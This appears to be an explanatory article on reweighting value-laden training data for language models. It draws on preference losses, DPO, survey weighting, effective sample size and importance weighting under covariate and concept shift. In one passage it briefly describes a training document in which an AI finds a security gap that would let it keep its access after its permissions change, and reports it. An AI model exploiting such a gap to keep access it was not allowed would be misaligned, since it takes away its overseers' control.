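# Reweighting value-laden training data: effects on model behavior when deployment differs from training

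## What reweighting means and what can differ at deployment

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on smaller sets of examples that show how an assistant should answer. Both stages include some value-laden data, meaning material that carries judgments about what is good, acceptable or harmful, such as a person's choice between two answers, a refusal of a dangerous request, or a story in which an AI behaves well. Developers rarely let all of this data count equally. Reweighting means changing how much examples count in training, whether by dropping some, repeating others, writing new ones, or multiplying the contribution of one group of raters.

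The source is the distribution the training data came from, and the target is the distribution the model is meant to serve. A deployment shift is any difference between the source and the data the model is actually used on. Developers often reweight the data they have to correct for this difference before deployment. Whether this works depends on which examples they reweighted and what changed afterward.

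### Three items of value-laden data

The first item is a preference pair with its rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, many on topics where the researchers expected people to disagree. A participant types a prompt, reads up to four answers and rates each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, and few public datasets include such detailed profiles. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) turn these ratings into comparisons and store each as a prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer and rater, written $(x, y^+, y^-, r)$.

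The second is a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful output, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals. They also rewrote the questions as instructions, so that a question about breaking into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions.

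The third is a document that shows an AI acting well. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated millions of documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one, written as a textbook chapter, an AI with broad research permissions finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions change, and reports it. The model learns to predict this text like any other, with no rater or user request involved.

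Training computes a loss for each item and adjusts the model to reduce it. For the document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text. Supervised safety tuning uses nearly the same loss for the refusal, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the harmful prompt and $y$ is the refusal.

A preference pair needs something else, because the preferred answer may be merely the less bad of two. One route is a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the scores. The loss is then

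$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons can identify only differences between scores, never their absolute level. Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning moves the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the one it started from.

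Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from that same penalized objective and solved it for the best possible language model. In the solution, the reward equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves a loss on the language model itself:

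$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Neither preference loss includes a variable for who the rater is. When two raters disagree about the same pair, their labels push the model in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on how much weight each label gets.

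### The weighted loss and the ways to change it

Written generally, with $\ell_i$ standing for whichever loss fits example $i$, reweighted training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i \, \ell_i(\theta).$$

Ordinary training sets every $w_i$ to the same value. Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum lies.

If every example has equal weight, a participant who supplied 200 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who supplied 20, so Sana and colleagues divide each rater's weight by that rater's number of comparisons. The DPO loss also applies its own weighting, in which a pair that the model currently ranks in the wrong order affects the parameters more than a pair it already ranks correctly. So $w_i$ sets an example's nominal share, but its actual influence also depends partly on the model's errors during training.

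Developers can change the weights directly by multiplying losses. They can also resample, drawing some examples more often than others, or select a subset, which gives everything outside it a weight of zero. Filtering is subset selection by content. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from one training corpus and replaced it with repeated draws from the remaining text, which slightly increased the weight of every other kind of text. Upsampling raises the share of one kind of material, either by repeating it or by adding new examples of it. Adding new examples is reweighting only in a loose sense, because it changes the source itself.

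Several of these methods have the same expected objective. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that giving a group's loss more weight and sampling the group more often produce the same loss when each training step uses the whole dataset. Doubling an example's loss is then the same as including it twice. But large models train on small random batches, where the two methods are no longer equivalent.

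*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) considers a case where two groups make up 40% and 60% of a population but 90% and 10% of the data. Correcting this with loss weights gives each example from the underrepresented group a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$ and each of the others about 0.44, so most training steps are small and about one in ten is very large. Resampling instead draws the underrepresented group 60% of the time and takes steps of ordinary size. The average step is the same under both methods, but the underrepresented group's term in the variance of the steps is 3.6 times its squared gradient under loss weights and 0.6 times under resampling. In a toy problem with two local minima, the large steps can move a weighted run out of the better minimum and leave it in the worse one. However, resampling repeats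 a small set of examples, which makes them easier to memorize.

Selection and weighting can diverge for a simpler reason. Sana and colleagues draw a panel of $k$ raters by a lottery that respects demographic quotas, and rater $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being on it. Training on one panel minimizes the average of its members' losses $L_i$. Averaged over all the panels the lottery might produce, that objective is

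$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i(\theta),$$

which is exactly what one gets by keeping every rater and using $\pi_i$ as the weight. A developer who trains on a single panel does not get the average, though. That model learns from the particular people drawn, on the prompts those people happened to write.

### What can change between training and use

A different population may judge or use the system at deployment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) imagine two groups of users who send a chatbot the message "I'm struggling with a loss". One group prefers a reply that affirms their faith, and the other prefers a secular reply.

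The requests may change while the people stay the same. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this by training models on answers to engineering questions and testing them on cooking questions, or by training them on safety judgments about cybercrime and testing them on judgments about violence. The kind of task may also change. A model that learned to refuse in conversation may later run commands on a computer, where a harmful act can be one step in a long job and nobody asks for it outright.

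In practice, these changes tend to occur together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* that when a developer moves from one preference dataset to another, the prompts, response styles, annotation rules and criteria for a good answer can all differ at once. A drop in performance alone therefore does not show which difference caused it.

Statisticians instead split the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and right answers $y$ into $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and ask which factor changed. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. If 2% of training prompts concern medicines and a pharmacy deploys the model, the share might rise to 40%, but the safe dose of ibuprofen stays the same. Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. In the example of the message about a loss, the words and the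 two candidate replies are the same, but the right choice between the replies is different. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) associates this kind of shift with categories defined relative to a frame of reference, which describes "acceptable" and "harmful" fairly well.

A change of raters can be either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what counts as the input. Suppose 20% of the source raters are religious and always choose the spiritual reply, while the rest always choose the secular one, and suppose 60% of the target population is religious. If the input is only the prompt and the replies, this is concept shift, since the share choosing the spiritual reply rises from 20% to 60%. It becomes covariate shift when the input also includes the rater's group, because only the mix of people has changed, not any individual's judgment. Weights of 3 on the religious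 raters and 0.5 on the others (importance weights, the ratio of target share to source share) then reproduce the 60%. This works only if the recorded group accounts for the disagreement between people. If religious users in the target population judge differently from religious raters in the source, there is still concept shift within the group, and the weights don't correct it.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that everything that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) lists two other names for this condition, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. Zhang and colleagues use the bereavement example to show how overlap fails in preference data. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, raters never get to choose a spiritual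 one. Even if a developer then multiplies the religious raters' weights by a hundred, the developer learns only which secular reply those raters dislike least.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that where the target extends beyond the source, the source distribution does not determine the right answer, however much data it supplies. The usual measure of concept shift can therefore take any value there. They instead match source inputs with target inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the right answers across each match. This requires a sensible notion of "nearby". Language requires one anyway, because almost every long prompt is new, so overlap can only mean that the source contains prompts of the same relevant kind. Three examples of a kind technically satisfy this condition, but even if they are heavily weighted, the result still rests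 on three examples, a loss of precision that statisticians express as a smaller effective sample size.

### Matching a population and departing from all of them

Some developers reweight to match a known target population. Sana and colleagues target US adults and use census and survey estimates to set quotas on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. With a known target, the weights can be right or wrong, at least for the chosen attributes, and anyone can check how far the weighted raters are from the population figures.

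Others deliberately reweight toward a mix that matches no existing population. PRISM contains both designs. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, but elsewhere they set quotas to give each region of the world similar representation, regardless of population. Adding extra safety data is an example of the second design. When Bianchi and colleagues add 2,000 refusals to 20,000 instructions, harmful requests make up about 9% of the mixture, which is not an estimate of how often users make them. That share is better read as a judgment of how bad mistakes on those requests are, since giving an example five times the weight treats a mistake on it as five times as bad.

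People use words like "balanced" and "representative" for both aims without distinguishing them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to separate them based on the role raters play. If raters extend the designers' own judgment, the designers should pick people who will reproduce it, and representativeness doesn't matter. If raters supply evidence, expertise matters for questions of fact, while a representative pool is one good source for questions about what a community believes. If raters hold some authority to decide how the system behaves, then on Coyne's account they must be selected randomly or representatively. The same developer can reasonably want medical experts for drug advice and a cross-section of the public for questions of offense.

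A developer who reweights data to match a population can measure errors in the weights before training. If the developer deliberately departs from the population, no population data gives the correct share of, for example, refusals, so the developer can only judge from the model's behavior whether the change was too small or too large.

### A testable definition of brittle behavior

Behavior is brittle if it looks right on data like the training data but fails after a modest change in people, wording, topic, language or task. Testing for this requires at least two sets of examples. The first is a held-out part of the source, which resembles the training data but is new to the model. The second differs from the source in a stated way, and the developer must not use it to train the model or choose the weights.

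Karouzos and colleagues subtract the target score from the source score and call the result the generalization gap. On its own the gap can mislead, because the target may simply be harder, for every model. Le and colleagues therefore compare two models on both sets. Carried over to reweighting, the comparison is between a model trained with the weights and one trained identically without them:

$$G_{\text{source}} = A_{\text{weighted}}(\text{source}) - A_{\text{unweighted}}(\text{source}),$$

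$$G_{\text{target}} = A_{\text{weighted}}(\text{target}) - A_{\text{unweighted}}(\text{target}),$$

where $A$ is the score on the behavior in question. Reweighting has produced brittle behavior when $G_{\text{source}}$ is clearly positive and $G_{\text{target}}$ is close to zero or negative. Suppose extra refusal data raises correct refusals from 60% to 95% on familiar harmful prompts, but only from 55% to 57% once someone rewords them. The gain is 35 points in one place and 2 in the other, and most of what the model learned was tied to the wording.

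The score has to count both harmful replies and needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would pass any test made only of harmful prompts, however reworded. Bianchi and colleagues include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?", to catch over-refusal. When the target population differs from the source raters, the right answers must come from the target population. Under concept shift, a model that consistently gives the replies the source raters liked may be wrong every time.

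## What survey statistics says about weighting people

Since at least 1940, survey statisticians have weighted respondents so that their samples match a known population. Occasionally they can measure their error against an election result or a government count. Developers who reweight raters use the same arithmetic but can seldom check their results this way, so the polling record is a useful guide to what such weights can fix.

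### Four ways to set the weights

Suppose person $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being sampled. Inverse-probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, gives that person the weight $1/\pi_i$, so someone with a 1 in 100 chance counts for 100 people. Let $y_i$ be the person's answer, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the person is sampled and 0 if not. The estimate of the population total is $\sum_i R_i y_i/\pi_i$. Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, each term averages $y_i$ over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased.

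This requires knowing $\pi_i$. Lohr (2007), in *Comment*, notes that textbook samples have such weights, but real surveys miss some people and get no response from others. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, gives the example of telephone polls that interview one adult per household. An adult who lives with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be interviewed as one who lives alone, so the textbook weight is the number of adults in the household. In practice this gives too much weight to people in large households, presumably because someone there is more often home to answer. Weighting by the square root of the number of adults matches the population better. In an opt-in sample, where people volunteer, nobody knows any of the probabilities.

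In post-stratification, the pollster sorts people into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and gives each respondent in cell $j$ the weight $N_j/n_j$, where $N_j$ is the number of people in that cell in the population and $n_j$ is the number who responded. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, works through an invented survey of university alumni. The 2007 cohort includes 10,000 people with bachelor's degrees, and 414 of them respond, so each respondent gets a weight of 10,000/414, or about 24.15.

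When people can decline to answer, all of these methods assume that within a weighting cell, those who answered resemble those who did not. In Kolenikov's example, this assumption fails for gender. Women were 52% of the people contacted in that cell but 63% of those who responded. All 414 respondents have the same weight, so women still make up 63% after weighting. If men and women answer a question differently, the estimate is biased, and no weight based on cohort and degree can correct it.

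Smaller cells make the assumption more plausible, but many soon have few or no respondents. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, in *Multilevel Calibration Weighting for Survey Data*, wanted to adjust a poll of 2,062 people for eight traits, which have 12,347 possible combinations. The combinations with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Kolenikov recommends at least 50 respondents per cell.

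Raking avoids the problem by matching one trait at a time. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler used it on blood donors in a large US election survey. Men were 53% of the donors in the sample but 46% in the blood centers' figures, so the first step multiplies every man's weight by 46/53 (about 0.87) and raises the women's weights to match. Adjusting for race then disturbs the balance of men and women, and adjusting for age disturbs both the sex and race balances. The procedure therefore cycles through the traits until every total is close enough to its target, in Soler's case within 0.2%.

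Raking matches the total for each trait but not for combinations of traits, which is harmless only if combinations have no extra effect on the answers or on who responds. One leading explanation for the state polling errors in the 2016 US presidential election is that such a combination mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe how many polls failed to account for white voters without college degrees, particularly in the Midwest.

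Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) predicts the average answer $\hat\theta_j$ in each cell with a regression, then averages the predictions using population counts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j \hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The regression is multilevel, meaning it also estimates how much cells differ from one another. It pulls each cell's estimate toward what the rest of the data predict, more strongly when the cell has few respondents. It can even make a prediction for a cell with no respondents, but the pollster needs population counts for every cell and a new model for every survey question.

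### What unequal weights cost

Weights that correct a bias usually make an estimate noisier. Suppose the answers are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$. The weighted average $\sum w_i y_i / \sum w_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $n$ answers has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size of the statistician Leslie Kish:

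$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 800 of 1,000 raters come from group A and 200 from group B, but the target population is split evenly between the groups, each A rater gets a weight of $500/800 = 0.625$ and each B rater gets $500/200 = 2.5$. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is $1{,}000^2/1{,}562.5 = 640$. With 990 raters from A and 10 from B, the weights are about 0.505 and 50, and the effective sample size is about 40.

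Adding more raters from group A would barely help. When each group gets half the total weight, the formula reduces to $4 n_A n_B/(n_A+n_B)$, which is always below $4n_B$. With ten people from group B and a million from group A, the effective size would still be just under 40.

An analyst who ignores the weights when computing uncertainty will underestimate it. Gelman reports a simulation of a New York City survey in which the true standard error for one question was 2.2 percentage points, but the formula for an unweighted random sample gave 1.2.

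### Weighted surveys checked against the truth

One heavily weighted respondent shifted the results of a 2016 election poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*. The poll followed about 3,000 panelists and usually had Donald Trump ahead when other polls favored Hillary Clinton. The New York Times' *How One 19-Year-Old Illinois Man Is Distorting National Polling Averages* traced part of the difference to a young Black man who supported Trump. A passage quoted by Gelman (2016) in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* says he at times counted 30 times as much as the average respondent, which is about 1% of the total weight in a sample of 3,000. He could improve Trump's national margin by 1 point, and when he dropped out of the seven-day sample, Clinton took the lead for the first time in a month.

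The *Los Angeles Times* replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) that his effect was often less than a point. It also discussed a second weight, which matched the panel to the 2012 vote. Some people claim to have voted for the winner when they didn't, so matching panelists' reported votes to the real result can leave too few actual Obama voters. Removing this weight generally shifted the poll by one to two points, which turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead in three of the poll's first 14 weeks.

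The errors were much larger in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three weighted surveys of US adults with official counts of first doses.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Main weighting variables | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | age, gender, state | 17 points |
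| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | age, sex, education, race, state, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | age, gender, education, race, income, region, partisanship (some waves) | 4.2 points |

Part of Facebook's error came from variables missing from its weighting. Adults with no more than a high school education were 39% of the population but 21% of its weighted sample. Household Pulse did weight on education and race and matched the population on both, yet it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the small Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender. This raised its overestimate by 1 point, to 2 points, compared with 11 points for Facebook. The way Axios-Ipsos recruited people seems to have mattered more than the weights. It contacted them by mail from a list of addresses and supplied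 internet access to those who lacked it.

In a more systematic test, Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared more than 30,000 opt-in interviews from three vendors with 24 benchmarks from federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and no method reduced it below 6. Weighting on voter registration, party, ideology and evangelical identity as well as the usual demographics removed a further 1.4 points on average. Replacing raking with a more elaborate method never reduced the error by more than 0.3 points.

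The gains depended on the topic. For questions about political engagement, where the initial error averaged 22.3 points, demographic weights removed 2.9 points and the larger set removed 11.7. For questions about personal finance, the political variables slightly increased the error. Weighting can even increase the overall error, as it did in 12 of 17 online samples in an earlier comparison that Mercer (2017) presented. A weighting variable has to be strongly related both to who responds and to the answer being measured, and standard demographics often are not.

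### Why more respondents don't cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted survey average. Let $\bar Y_n$ be the average among the $n$ people who answered, $\bar Y_N$ the average among all $N$ people, and $f = n/N$ the share who answered. As before, $R$ is 1 for people who answered and 0 for the rest. The error equals the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ across the population, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

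$$\bar Y_n - \bar Y_N = \rho_{R,Y} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

The first factor is the correlation between answering the survey and the answer itself, and $\sigma_Y$ is the spread of answers in the population. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample if people report their answers accurately.

Random sampling makes the correlation tiny, around $1/\sqrt{N}$. When people select themselves, the correlation can stay the same however many of them respond. From a large 2016 election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for supporting Trump. At that correlation, a survey answered by 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, has an error of $0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5$, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size. But the stated margin of error for the 2.3 million responses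 would be about 0.06 points, much smaller than the actual error.

Kish's formula does not measure this error. Facebook's weights varied moderately, so by that formula its 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of roughly 170,000. Bradley and colleagues, counting bias as well, estimated that the effective sample size was below 10 in April 2021. Pew's researchers also found that going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

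Weights can reduce the correlation in Meng's formula, which is their purpose, but they also replace $1-f$ with $1-f+CV^2$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In a small sample from a large population, this replacement multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{1+CV^2}$. For the 800 and 200 raters above, the factor is 1.25, so the weights reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than a fifth. For the 990 and 10 raters, the factor is about 5, so they would have to cut it by more than about four-fifths.

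Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that this framework covers only one use of a survey. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. By early May, its ranking of states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official one. Matching its ranking that summer would have taken a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000 people, rather than ten. They also argued that the measured correlation mixes selection with inaccurate answers. Bradley and colleagues had already answered part of their objection by showing that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Still, Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that one dataset can be poor for estimating a level and useful for a ranking. Meng also defines data quality relative to a particular analysis.

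### When to leave the weights out, and how to tame them

The case for weights is strongest when the goal is to estimate a population average. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) accept weights for that purpose but object to using them by default in regressions that estimate causal effects. Researchers weight such regressions to gain precision, to correct for selection that depends on the outcome, or to estimate the average of an effect that varies between people. For each motive, Solon and colleagues found situations where it doesn't apply, though researchers often assume it does. They recommend diagnostic checks before deciding whether to weight.

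A rule that Gelman relays on his blog explains much of this. If the weights depend only on variables already in the regression, and the regression has the right form, the unweighted estimate is unbiased and more precise than the weighted one. Suppose a regression predicts each rater's choice and includes a separate term for group B. The estimate for B then depends only on the 200 B raters, so multiplying all their weights by 2.5 doesn't change it.

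Gelman's 2007 paper opens with "Survey weighting is a mess", but it includes a case where he found a weighted estimate more believable than a regression estimate. In the New York survey, the estimated rise in the share of adults in good health between 1999 and 2001 was 3.4 percentage points using weighted averages and 6.6 using a regression that controlled for the weighting variables. He preferred the weighted figure because he and his colleagues had built the weights for this kind of citywide average.

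When weights are needed, the usual remedy for extreme ones is trimming, which caps them. Capping the ten B raters' weights at 10 instead of 50 raises the effective size from about 40 to 287, but lowers group B's share of the total weight from 50% to 17%. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the university center behind the 2016 poll, refused to trim because he preferred a noisier estimate to one that underrepresented young people and African Americans. He added that removing the Illinois panelist would have moved the popular vote estimate by less than one percent, well within the poll's stated uncertainty.

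Gelman thought this was a false choice, since MRP automatically limits the influence of a lone respondent. In a simple version of the model, MRP is equivalent to shrinking each weight toward 1, by an amount that depends on the cell's size and how much cells truly differ. Suppose the variance of opinion within groups is ten times the variance between them. The ten B raters' weights then fall from 50 to about 34 each, group B's share falls to 34%, and the effective sample size rises to about 85. The model shrinks the weights less when the groups differ more on a question, so no single set of weights is best for all questions.

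Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to keep the same weights for every question. Their calibration method matches the total for each trait exactly, as raking does, but matches combinations of traits only approximately, and it penalizes variance in the weights. The analyst can plot the remaining imbalance against the effective sample size and choose a tradeoff between them. If too much imbalance remains for a question, the analyst can use a regression for that question to estimate the resulting bias and subtract it. This improved the estimates on the 2016 poll, but it still relies on the assumption about people within cells.

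### From surveys to training data

Pools of raters are often opt-in samples too, so Pew's result is probably the most relevant evidence. Matching raters to the census may leave most of the selection bias in place if the bias comes from traits nobody recorded, such as patience with long answers. It is also not yet known whether demographic cells predict judgments of AI answers at all.

The loss of precision from weighting also carries over to training, whatever the source of the weights, including the lottery probabilities that Sana and colleagues use. Inaccurate responses are another problem in both surveys and training. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual weighting methods assume accurate responses, but opt-in surveys contain substantial measurement error. If a rater with a weight of 50 makes a careless error, training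 counts it 50 times.

The main difference is that a survey estimates one mean, while training fits a function that scores many answers to many prompts. An effective size of 640 describes the precision of a single average over all raters. If ten raters from group B each judge five pairs, and the prompts cover 100 topics, at least half the topics have no judgment from group B. Overlap fails on those topics, and the model has to extrapolate from group B's choices on other topics or from group A's choices.

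Weights that are right overall can also be wrong for part of the data. Soler found that the Democratic vote among federal employees was 48% under the election survey's national weights and 57% under weights matched to the federal workforce. Similarly, a rater pool could match the national population while its members who ask medical questions differ from the patients who will use the product.

Some survey errors matter less in preference training. If a rater scores every answer ten points too high, the error cancels out when the scores are converted to comparisons, much as the Facebook survey could rank states despite a shared bias. But if raters as a group favor flattering answers, the comparisons will be biased.

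A developer may also not know the makeup of the population to match. Party identification, for example, has no official count. *Survey Statistics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) describes using older exit polls as an anchor, assuming that party loyalties change slowly. A new product's user base can change much faster. A training method closer to MRP would give the reward model the rater's group as an input, then average its predicted scores, weighting each group by its share of current users. The developer could then update the shares without retraining the reward model, but the predictions for a group with ten raters would still depend on those ten people and on what the model inferred from the other raters.

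## When weighted training helps if the inputs change

Weights can correct the training loss exactly and still produce a worse model, depending on what the model can represent and how uneven the weights are. Statisticians have analyzed this most fully for covariate shift.

### From a source average to a target average

Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the probabilities of input $x$ in the source and the target, and let $p(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of right answers, the same in both. For any quantity $g(x,y)$, such as a model's loss, multiplying and dividing by $p_S(x)$ gives

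$$\mathbb{E}_T[g] = \sum_{x,y} p_T(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,g(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_S(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,g(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,g(x,y)].$$

The ratio $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the importance weight. A developer who knows it can estimate the loss on the target using only labeled source examples.

The derivation requires overlap, because the ratio is undefined where $p_S(x)$ is zero and $p_T(x)$ is not. It also requires $p(y \mid x)$ to be the same in source and target. If it differs, the weighted average combines the target's inputs with the source's answers, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake.

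In the earlier pharmacy example, prompts about medicines rise from 2% to 40%, so they get a weight of 20 and all others get about 0.61.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

The identity holds for every model, but weighting doesn't improve all of them. Shimodaira (2000) showed that it helps when the model is misspecified, meaning it cannot represent the true relation exactly. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the result. A misspecified model has to make errors somewhere, and ordinary training puts them where the source has few examples. A well-specified model reaches the true relation without weights.

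Suppose the inputs are 0, 1 and 2 and the right answer is $x^2$. The three values make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the source but 10%, 30% and 60% of the target, so the importance weights are 1/6, 1 and 6. With unlimited source data, fitting a straight line without weights gives $y = 1.67x - 0.13$. This line is off by 0.13 at $x=0$ but by 0.8 at $x=2$, where most of the target lies. Its mean squared error is 0.16 on the source and 0.47 on the target.

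The weighted line is $y = 2.33x - 0.80$, and the two errors swap, becoming 0.16 on the target and 0.47 on the source. No straight line passes through all three points, so the weights only determine where the line fits badly. A developer who checked the weighted model on held-out source data would conclude that weighting had made it worse.

Now suppose that the true relation is a line, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers. Both methods converge on the true line, so weighting has no benefit here. It increases the error from noise because the weighted fit relies heavily on the 10% of examples at $x=2$. With $n$ examples, noise adds about $6.2\sigma^2/n$ to the weighted line's target error, compared with $4.2\sigma^2/n$ for the unweighted line.

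The same noise affects the curved case, where weighting removes 0.31 of error and adds about $1.9\sigma^2/n$. Weighting therefore lowers the total error once $n$ exceeds roughly $6.25\sigma^2$, which is about 625 examples if the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

### What large weights cost

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted term is at most $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, the second moment of the weights. An average of $n$ such terms therefore has a standard error of at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]/n}$. Importance weights average 1 over the source, so $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is the large-sample version of Kish's effective sample size. In the pharmacy example, the second moment is $0.4^2/0.02 + 0.6^2/0.98$, or about 8.4, so 10,000 source prompts have an effective sample size of about 1,200.

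This reasoning covers a model chosen in advance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) extended it to a model selected by the weighted training, and their bound on the target error also grows with the square root of the second moment. In one case that Gogolashvili and colleagues analyze, the guaranteed error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when the weights have an upper limit but only like $n^{-1/4}$ when they may not, so halving it takes 16 times the data instead of 4. Part of this slowdown comes from the shift itself, and no learning method can avoid that part.

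Developers can accept some bias in exchange for steadier weights. Clipping caps the weights, as trimming does in surveys. An exponent $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 replaces $w$ with $w^\lambda$, which pulls every weight toward 1. A relative density ratio divides the target probability by a mixture of both distributions, $\alpha p_T + (1-\alpha)p_S$, so no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. Applied to the line and the curve, these methods give:

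| Weighting | Weights at 0, 1 and 2 | Target error with unlimited data | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 | 100% |
| Relative ratio, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.29, 1, 1.71 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Exponent, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.41, 1, 2.45 | 0.22 | 62% |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.17, 1, 2 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Full importance weights | 0.17, 1, 6 | 0.16 | 26% |

Compared with full weighting, taking the square root of the weights keeps about four-fifths of the improvement and more than doubles the effective sample size. Theory also supports such compromises. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that clipping can improve the convergence rate if the threshold suits the problem. In *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, Liu and Guo (2025) found that truncating unbounded weights gives nearly the best possible rate for well-specified models.

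The right amount of correction depends on things the developer usually doesn't know, such as the noise level and how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, illustrate this by fitting a line to 50 points on a wavy curve, with source inputs centered on 1 and target inputs on 2. The second moment of the weights is about 15, so the effective sample size is only a little over three. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 gave a lower target error than either full weighting or none.

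They then used a linear model to predict birth weights in the United States in 2024 from samples of 50 to 200 births in 2016. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, though the gap was smaller at 200. Clipping the top tenth of the weights hardly helped. The best results came from averaging models fitted with different exponents, with a penalty that favors the unweighted model when it is well-specified.

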